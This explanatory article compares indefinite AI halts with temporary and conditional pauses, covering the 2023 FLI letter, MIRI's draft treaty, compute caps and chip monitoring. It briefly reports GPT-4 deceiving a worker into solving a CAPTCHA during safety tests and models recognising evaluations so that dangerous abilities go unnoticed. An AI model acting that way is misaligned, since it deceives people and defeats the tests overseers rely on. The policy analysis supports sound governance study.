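# Indefinite AI halts compared with temporary and conditional pauses

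## What the proposals would stop, and how to compare them

An AI halt or pause is a deliberate stop to training the most capable AI systems, which developers could adopt voluntarily or governments could impose. Calls for one became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months. People who share the letter's concerns have since proposed very different plans. Some would let training continue until a test reveals a dangerous ability, some would stretch development over a decade, and others would ban the largest training runs worldwide with no date for resuming them.

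All of these plans respond to the worry that people might not be able to control AI more capable than themselves. Developers do not yet know how to ensure alignment, meaning that a system pursues the aims its makers intend. This problem would matter most with superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) fear that such a system could permanently disempower humanity, deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing another goal.

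### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units whose connection strengths determine what the network does. These strengths are numbers called weights, which are set by an automated process called training rather than by hand. Training feeds the network examples, checks its output, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A frontier training run is the computation that produces a model at least as capable as the best existing ones.

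*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that drew on more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers expose a neural network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Post-training then refines the network, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, which a program can check. It needs less computation and more human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

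Inference, the use of a finished model to do things like answer a question, needs far less hardware than training. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train can run on only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues also work. The main reason to aim a stop at training is that inspectors can find a building that holds 100,000 chips much more easily than a rack that holds eight.

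Copying makes the asymmetry worse. The weights of the top open models, which anyone may download, take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett argues that once a dangerous model exists, its owner may have no way to prove to other countries that every copy is gone. Governments would then have to monitor inference too, down to small clusters. So it matters a great deal whether a stop takes effect before or after someone trains a dangerous model.

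Training and inference have also become harder to separate. Reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, perform better with more computation at the time of use. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and from this extra computation, and less from size alone. Developers can also use distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher"; some researchers have refined very capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it helps weaker developers catch up. If a ban covered only frontier training runs, existing models could therefore still improve somewhat, and their abilities could still spread.

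### How large the largest runs are

The usual measure of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, as Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) explains. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication. People in the field call computing power, and the total a run consumes, "compute". The arithmetic behind a total is simple:

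total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of peak speed achieved

If 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. A regulator who knows how many chips a company has can therefore work out in advance roughly how large a run it could attempt. This makes a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies, attractive as a legal line.

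The largest training run on public record is about that size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That record is probably out of date, since companies seldom publish the figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. This is one person's inference, but it is a reason to treat Epoch's figure as a minimum.

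Computing capacity has grown even where nobody has used it for a single giant training run. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that the 2023 letter used as its yardstick, was the most capable model available at the time. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre in December 2025 could train more than 20 models of that scale a month, and expected one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over 225 a month by the end of 2027. A limit that looks strict when drafted can look quite different three years later.

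Final training runs also use a smaller share of compute than the attention they get suggests. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. Those experiments produce better methods, and a rule that covered only the largest runs would not restrict them.

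### Why better methods matter as much as more chips

For years, AI models improved so regularly with more training compute and data that researchers began to speak of scaling laws, but the pattern has limits. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts the disappointment over GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released that February. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believed that OpenAI itself rated it below a smaller Anthropic model at coding. Training compute, measured in FLOP, is thus only a loose proxy for ability.

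The alternative is a capability threshold, which applies a rule once a model reaches a measured level of ability, for example at cyberattack. This targets the abilities people fear directly, but someone must measure them, usually when the model already exists. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed. Anyone who designs a stop therefore has to trade how easily a threshold can be checked against how closely it tracks danger.

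Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed FLOP line corresponds to greater capability over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes two ways to measure this progress, as the fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of ability or as the rise in ability at a fixed compute budget. Barnett notes that estimates of the fall range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

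A rough model shows how much. Write *C* for the FLOP in a run and *A* for the efficiency of the methods, relative to some starting year. Then

effective compute = *C* × *A*

If *C* grows fivefold a year and *A* threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. If a law froze *C*, effective compute would still grow threefold a year. Scher and colleagues suggest a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run, and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. If a treaty imposed that cap and *A* kept growing threefold a year, developers could train a model equal to Grok 4 under the cap after about 5.7 years (log 500 ÷ log 3). If *A* grew sixtyfold a year, they would need about a year and a half. This is why Barnett thinks governments would probably have to restrict some AI research as well if they wanted to hold development back for more than a few months.

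The model assumes that *C* and *A* move independently, but they may not. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured efficiency gains may themselves result from growing compute. It extrapolates that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help mainly at large scale. If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow progress in methods, and it would stay effective longer than the calculations above imply. But the evidence concerns pre-training, and much recent improvement has come after that stage.

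### Overhang

Whatever a pause doesn't stop can create overhang, which is unused capacity, such as chips or methods, that builds up during the pause and allows a jump when training resumes. Suppose developers stop frontier training for six months but keep buying chips and improving methods at the rates above. Their next run could use about four times the effective compute of their last one (the square root of 15 is 3.9). That would put them roughly where they would have been without the pause, except that nobody would have learned from the intermediate models. Whether the pause helped would depend on how people used the six months.

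Overhang can also build up in hardware. In *AI 2040*, a scenario for a long stop from the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to hold back AI software while they continue to build data centres. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The extra compute could help safety research, but if the deal collapsed in 2040, developers would have about ten thousand times the hardware to race with. The objection is weaker against a plan that also limits chips, though such a plan would require governments to control much more.

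### Halt, pause and slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. The analyst Ed Zitron complained in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that "nobody has given a substantive explanation of what 'slowdown' means." "Pause" is also unclear, because people have used it for anything from six months to forever, so both words need fixed meanings.

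A *halt* is an open-ended stop on frontier training, meant to last until stated conditions hold, or permanently. A *pause* has a time limit or is tied to a trigger, and training is expected to resume afterwards. In a *slowdown*, training continues at a deliberately slower pace than developers could reach. The expectation of resuming separates a pause from a halt, but a pause becomes a halt in practice if a company stops at a danger sign and never finds adequate safeguards. The campaign group PauseAI, despite its name, wants a halt as defined here.

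The three proposals also require more of the same tools than their names suggest. Barnett argues that a government needs largely the same means to slow or steer AI development as to halt it, above all the ability to monitor what large clusters of chips are doing. The proposals differ mostly in how their supporters answer four questions.

*What starts the stop?* It may begin on an agreed date, when a treaty takes effect, or at a trigger, meaning an event or measurement such as a model's result on a test of hacking skill. A stop that begins immediately doesn't depend on a test, but it imposes its burdens before anyone has shown that the danger is near.

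The narrowest proposals cover only training runs above some size. Broader ones also cover algorithm research, chip production, or the release and use of finished models. Wider coverage leaves a smaller overhang but applies the rules to more people and firms.

*Who enforces it?* A company can bind itself, a government can bind the companies in its territory, and a group of governments can inspect one another. A state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so Barnett concludes that almost any sustained restraint needs international verification.

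*What ends it?* The exit condition may be a date, a piece of evidence or a decision by an authorized body. One kind of evidence is a safety case, a documented argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use.

### Five families of proposal

- The six-month pause of the 2023 letter would have applied to all laboratories at once and to systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- The indefinite, enforced halt has its most detailed form in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap training and restrict research until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.
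- Under a capability-triggered pause, developers carry on until a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, and then stop unless they have adequate safeguards. Such "if-then" commitments appear in the safety frameworks of AI companies, 12 of which published or updated one in 2025, by the count of Bengio and colleagues.
- Campaigners such as PauseAI demand a stop until someone has shown that more powerful AI is safe, and some activists want one that never ends.
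- A slowdown of planned length has a target date. The AI Futures Project would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, through what Rodriguez and Cox summarise as about a decade of slower and more transparent development. Amodei's suggestions are looser, and include a "speed limit" on AI that builds improved versions of itself, which AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* lists among the hardest to agree with rival states.

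## The six-month pause of March 2023

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree to this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

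Much AI research would have continued. Companies could have kept selling their existing systems, and the institute wanted researchers to use the time to make those systems more accurate, secure and easy to understand. It also wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside experts auditing compliance. Meanwhile, governments would set up AI regulators, track large stocks of computing hardware and make developers liable for harm.

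Three weeks later the institute turned its requests to governments into seven recommendations, in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). The most demanding concerned computing power. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before using large numbers of specialised chips, suppliers would have to check who their customers were, and software built into the chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Independent auditors would certify general-purpose systems before release. Developers would also be strictly liable for harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The remaining recommendations covered national AI agencies, leaks of model weights, public money for safety research, and ways to identify AI-generated content. None of the seven depended on the laboratories pausing.

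### Who signed

Institute staff wrote the letter in consultation with the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatures at first. The letter had over 30,000 by September 2023 and 31,810 by August 2026, so nearly everyone who signed did so in the first six months. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

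Some of the early signatures on the letter were false. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they included those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who opposed the pause. The institute said in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that people had shared the letter before its release date and maliciously added names, and that it had since tightened its checks.

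### The case for stopping

The institute believed that the companies' leaders would like a pause but felt they had to keep training larger models because their competitors would. If every laboratory publicly committed to a pause at the same time, none would lose its place by stopping. The institute therefore insisted that the pause include all the key actors and be verifiable, since a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure a rival.

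Its other main concern was that developers could not predict what a larger model would be able to do. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, explained in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the letter's title used the word "experiments" for this reason. In OpenAI's safety tests, testers had got GPT-4 to trick a human worker into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The institute therefore wanted to put the burden of proof on developers, who should build powerful systems only once they had good grounds for confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, with stronger grounds needed for more powerful systems.

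To show that the worry was widespread among experts, the institute cited a 2022 survey of over 700 of them. Nearly half gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome for humanity, such as extinction. The survey measures only opinion, but 10% would be an extraordinary risk to accept in any other industry. The institute also contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate that only about 100 researchers worked full-time on AI safety, though it thought the true number was probably higher.

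The institute argued that scientists had paused research before. In the 1970s they stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because of possible hazards. At the Asilomar conference in 1975 they prohibited certain experiments and agreed on rules for conducting the others, and biotechnology then advanced quickly. Asilomar is a good precedent for a temporary pause but a weaker one for getting companies to stop, because the scientists who paused were mostly academics without billions of dollars of investment at stake.

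### Why GPT-4, and why six months

A limit just above GPT-4 would affect no existing products and only a few developers. To make the limit measurable, the institute suggested using the total compute of a training run as a proxy for a model's power. It used an estimate that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as the next largest model and about seventy times as much as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

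The Future of Life Institute never set a threshold in FLOP. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A threshold would have made this clear, though it would have needed regular revision as data centres grew.

The choice of six months is harder to explain, because the institute conceded in its FAQ that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped a pause would focus political attention on them and, in the words of the policy paper, "hold the moving target still" while governments began work. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up.

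If six months is too short for a determined rival to catch up, it is probably also too short to set up a regulator or work out how to prove a system safe. The letter set a minimum length but no maximum, and the institute's policy paper described the pause as lasting until laboratories had protocols that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody knew how to meet that standard in 2023, so the six-month pause could have become an indefinite halt if the laboratories had taken the standard literally.

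### Objections at the time

Some critics thought the institute was worried about the wrong things. Its letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell. In a reply for DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, the four supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and distracted from existing harms. They listed worker exploitation, data taken without consent, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data and answer for what their products do.

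The institute answered that people could work on present and future harms at once, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. The critics were wrong that the letter addressed no existing problems, since its proposals on liability and the labelling of synthetic media bear on several. Their objection to the pause itself was stronger. The institute had explicitly exempted products already on the market, so stopping new training runs would not have helped the people those products were harming.

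Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the same point in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil. They also thought the institute was treating AI like nuclear weapons, which governments can contain because they are expensive and hard to make. Language models were far cheaper, the knowledge was widespread, and a model in the same class as GPT-3 could already run on a 2020 laptop. They believed larger models were no longer the main source of new abilities, and that both abilities and risks would come from connecting models to other software. They preferred to regulate each application through product safety and consumer protection law.

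The laptop example shows that a finished model is hard to contain, but the institute wanted to stop frontier training, and nobody could train a frontier model on a laptop. The claim about size was partly right but early, since the shift away from scale became pronounced only in 2025.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, called the pause "a terrible idea". According to Fortune, he argued that AI was already helping people in education, healthcare and food, and that no pause could work without government enforcement. He thought enforcement would be even worse, because governments would be stopping a technology they did not understand and harming competition and innovation. He and LeCun made their case in an online discussion that VentureBeat said drew thousands of viewers. Ng also doubted that six months would matter much, since he expected it to take decades to reach artificial general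 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. The institute agreed that a voluntary pause might fail and had therefore asked for a moratorium as a fallback, but it and Ng disagreed about whether governments could be trusted to run one.

Other critics suspected that commercial rivalry motivated the letter. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued that the pause would hold OpenAI in place while other companies, many of them employers of signatories, improved their own models. Musk made the suspicion easy to believe. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, his foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and in July 2023 he announced a competitor, xAI, which later trained Grok 4. None of this shows that the institute's reasons were wrong, and its view that six months was too short to catch up has proved fairly accurate.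 Google, which had far more resources than most, did not announce a model it presented as better than GPT-4 until December 2023.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, refused to sign for the opposite reason, because he thought the institute was asking for too little.

### What happened afterwards

No major developer paused in response to the letter. Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google said little in the first days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail, and OpenAI did not commit to stopping. By the end of May the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown". A year after the letter, Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up.

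Governments did adopt parts of what the institute had asked for:

- In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- In November 2023, at the first global AI Safety Summit, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they promised to cooperate on safe AI but accepted no limits on training.
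- In March 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act. It includes a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk and its developer takes on extra duties, such as testing. Developers may still train models of any size.

It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the institute had recommended the draft as a model for auditing. GPT-4 and ChatGPT would have alarmed politicians anyway. The letter probably had more effect on what people felt able to say in public. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said this had been his main goal, because people had been afraid that voicing their worries would make them look like scaremongers (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). He said he had never expected an immediate pause.

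Tegmark now hoped to get a pause through regulation. Drug companies in the United States cannot sell a medicine until regulators accept that it is safe and effective, and he thought a similar rule for AI would slow the riskiest projects while their developers gathered evidence. Each company would wait as long as its own system required, so nobody would have to choose a number of months for the whole industry.

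Other signatories disagreed about how well the six months had gone. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Bengio praised governments' openness to discussion, and Russell joked that humanity had finally read an email from approaching aliens after years of sending an out-of-office reply. The psychologist Gary Marcus was much less pleased, citing plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws and no major company willing to disclose its training data. Aguirre complained that governments still had no means of halting development if it became dangerous.

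By March 2024 Aguirre was calling for outside restrictions on the companies, since they had shown that they put speed first. He also criticised companies that planned to continue until their experiments became "manifestly dangerous" and only then consider stopping.

The institute has not withdrawn its request. "We still call for a pause," Aguirre told Filan (2025) in an interview that February. He did not mention six months, and wanted the pause on AGI to last until there was a much better system for managing the risks. He also wanted mandatory licences for frontier systems, with stricter requirements for more powerful ones. He thought nobody should build superintelligence without something like a mathematical proof of safety, and that September the institute called for a prohibition on it. Aguirre also said that the letter had changed the institute, which had taken a stronger advocacy role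 since opposing the major companies so directly.

After company heads themselves called for a slowdown, the magazine Nautilus reported in autumn 2026 that the governments of the United States and China had so far refused to slow AI through regulation. The institute welcomed the calls for "pacing" that world leaders made at the United Nations that September, but said the situation required "practical solutions".

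## The indefinite, treaty-enforced halt

In an article for TIME on 29 March 2023, Yudkowsky explained why he had refused to sign the letter. He thought a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but that making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years. He therefore called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, which would bind governments and armed forces as well as companies.

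He wanted governments to shut down every large GPU cluster and every large training run. They would cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and lower the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and quickly reach agreements with one another, so that developers could not move the banned work abroad. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it was not seeking an advantage. The one exception he could imagine was AI trained only on problems in biology, without text from the internet and without learning to talk or plan, and he would have dropped even that if it complicated matters.

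The article got a lot of attention. It came up at a White House press briefing, according to a commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a forum post that quoted it at length. Readers of the post disagreed about whether such a large demand would help. One feared that it would alienate people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. Another sent the article to four friends outside the field. After reading it, one of the friends favoured slowing AI drastically, and another found the article overwrought.

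Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the plan. He left most of it unspecified, including how high the cap should be, how many GPUs make a cluster "large", and who would inspect the clusters. His colleagues at MIRI later worked out these details.

### From a demand to a draft treaty

Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) calls its preferred course "Off Switch and Halt". Governments would first build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, then later use them to stop frontier work. A government that doubted the danger could agree to build the off switch without agreeing to use it. The drawback is that training would continue in the meantime.

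Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, opposed waiting in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 with an online supplement, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The proposed treaty would have no end date. Its drafters advise against merely keeping the option of a halt open, because they doubt that the danger will become much clearer before it is too late. They admit that they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

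That November, Scher and colleagues reworked the draft into the agreement that remains the most detailed plan for a halt. They kept the numerical limits and mostly changed who would make the decisions. They intend the agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, has the same limits and suggests how the United States and China might reach the agreement in stages.

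### Who would make the decisions

The agreement would prohibit superintelligence, which Scher and colleagues define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector could hardly test a system against that definition, so they add a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the agreed limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Governments would then have to prove only that a training run was too large, not what its developer intended.

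An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could act only when both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check training runs and propose changes to the limits. Its Director-General could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The two governments would also check on each other with their own inspectors and intelligence agencies.

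The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* more closely resembled existing arms treaties. Any state could join an International Superintelligence Agency and have one vote in its general conference. A fifteen-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten elected members, would make most decisions by majority vote. The drafters mentioned starting with only the United States and China as an alternative. Scher and colleagues chose this option because, they argued, these two countries lead AI development and a small council could adapt the rules more easily.

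A council of only the United States and China would not always act faster than a larger one. If training methods improved and the council needed to lower the cap, either government could refuse, and the old cap would stand. In a council of fifteen that voted by majority, no single country could block the change. Yudkowsky's steadily falling cap would therefore depend on Washington and Beijing agreeing to each reduction. Other countries would have to accept the limits without a vote, although the council could admit more members or invite non-members to its discussions. MIRI says the council would consist of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately".

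The United States and China could not halt AI by themselves for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in nearly every other state by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions.

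Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many countries do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors under a separate agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

### Which training runs would be legal

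The rules for a new training run depend on its size:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without reporting it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must report the code, the data and the planned amount of computation in advance. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must then approve the run in writing. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if its abilities look worrying.
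- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal unless the technical body grants an exemption.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are free to download, so governments could not stop people from using them, but they could try to prevent major improvements.

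The authors would also count operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total, so a developer could not get under the cap by using less precise arithmetic.

Several well-known models would exceed the limit. In the table, DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company and gpt-oss-120B is an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Multiple of the cap |
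|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | above 10²⁵ | more than 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

Scher and colleagues describe the cap as slightly below the compute used for models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3. That description fits V3, whose developers used unusually little compute for its ability, but the largest training runs of the time used hundreds of times as much compute as the cap allows. MIRI notes that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

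GPT-3 would fall in the middle band. By the estimate the Future of Life Institute used in 2023, it took about one-seventieth as much compute to train as GPT-4, which puts it a little above 10²³ FLOP. Developers could therefore still train models of GPT-3's size with inspectors present, and with 2025 methods these would be much better than GPT-3.

The authors would rather limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what countries already have.

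Permission for medium-sized runs would be harder to get under the later agreement than under the draft treaty. Under the draft, a run was approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days, though the agency could extend the deadline. Under the later agreement, both inspectors must approve. The text lists no grounds on which they may refuse, so either China or the United States could block a medium-sized run in the other country for commercial reasons. Mutual suspicion might make this veto necessary, but the veto would also give each government power over the other's industry.

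Scher and colleagues also added a whitelist of training techniques. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on the list, and inspectors would check the code for anything new. The aim is to prevent better methods from making up for the limit on compute. The list might also expose illegal research, since an unfamiliar technique in someone's code would be evidence that somebody had developed it.

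### Finding and watching the chips

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. The agreement measures clusters in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Governments would have to move any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into a declared facility, or declare and monitor it where it is. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. The book treats only eight chips as clearly safe.

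Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, worked together over a network, or were in machines whose connections carried more than 25 gigabits a second. An owner could not avoid the rule by putting eight chips in each of three rooms, and home internet connections are too slow to reach that speed.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. An H100 works about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them running at half their peak speed perform roughly

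16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Sixteen chips would need a little over seven days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for reporting a training run, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the cap on new models. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a run that should have been reported, but would find it impractical to break the cap. The limit on further training of existing models, 10²³ FLOP, is easier to evade. The same chips would reach it in about 73 days, so their owner could secretly give a downloaded model as much extra training as an authorised developer could.

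Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, gather them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them, updated every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give two weeks' notice. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as customers of cloud computing companies already do.

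Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s by their size and power use, and could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that clusters below 100 would be hard to find. Police and inspectors would have to find the smaller clusters through sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

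A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in about twelve days and 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-4, in about four months. It would take sixteen years to match Grok 4's training compute. A cluster of 10,000 could do that in about 19 months, but agencies would probably notice it. So with 2025 methods, a cluster small enough to stay hidden could break the agreement but not reach the 2025 frontier in any useful time. Better methods would shorten all of these times.

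New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors in them. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, which would give those countries a reason to join.

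Finally, inspectors would have to establish what the chips are doing. The annotations in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* list several methods:

- Inspectors could be present in person or watch through tamper-proof cameras.
- They could measure power, heat and network traffic.
- They could repeat a declared computation elsewhere to see whether the results match.
- They could limit the speed of the connections between chips. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does, so a cluster with slow connections can run a finished model but cannot train a large one.

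If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

This plan is considerably milder than closing large clusters altogether, which Yudkowsky had wanted. It relies on the judgement, made in August 2025, that running existing models could do little to advance superintelligence. The drafters expected monitoring to become harder, and perhaps impossible, as AI improved. Inspectors can tell much more easily whether a cluster is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing forbidden research.

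### Limits on research

Since better methods could make up for fewer chips, the agreement would also restrict research. MIRI lists the main targets as methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or far cheaper to train, training spread across many sites, more powerful or efficient AI chips, and new ways of making them. The technical body would classify each kind of restricted work as controlled, so that it could continue under supervision, or banned. Governments could not fund, publish, teach or otherwise assist banned research, and each would need an agency to enforce the rules at home.

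These limits are narrower than those in the draft treaty, which would have restricted any improvement in the ability or efficiency of frontier models. From the start, the draft would also have covered research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, whereas Scher and colleagues would add it only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Their version would affect fewer scientists but be harder to apply, because researchers often cannot tell whether an idea will bring a small or dramatic gain until they try it.

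Verification would depend more on monitoring people than on monitoring machines. The proposal estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, that about 70,000 people attend leading AI conferences, and that only a few hundred researchers are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview these people, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations, and governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but the proposal acknowledges that a few researchers using ordinary computers to pursue another approach to AI might go unnoticed.

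### What would remain allowed

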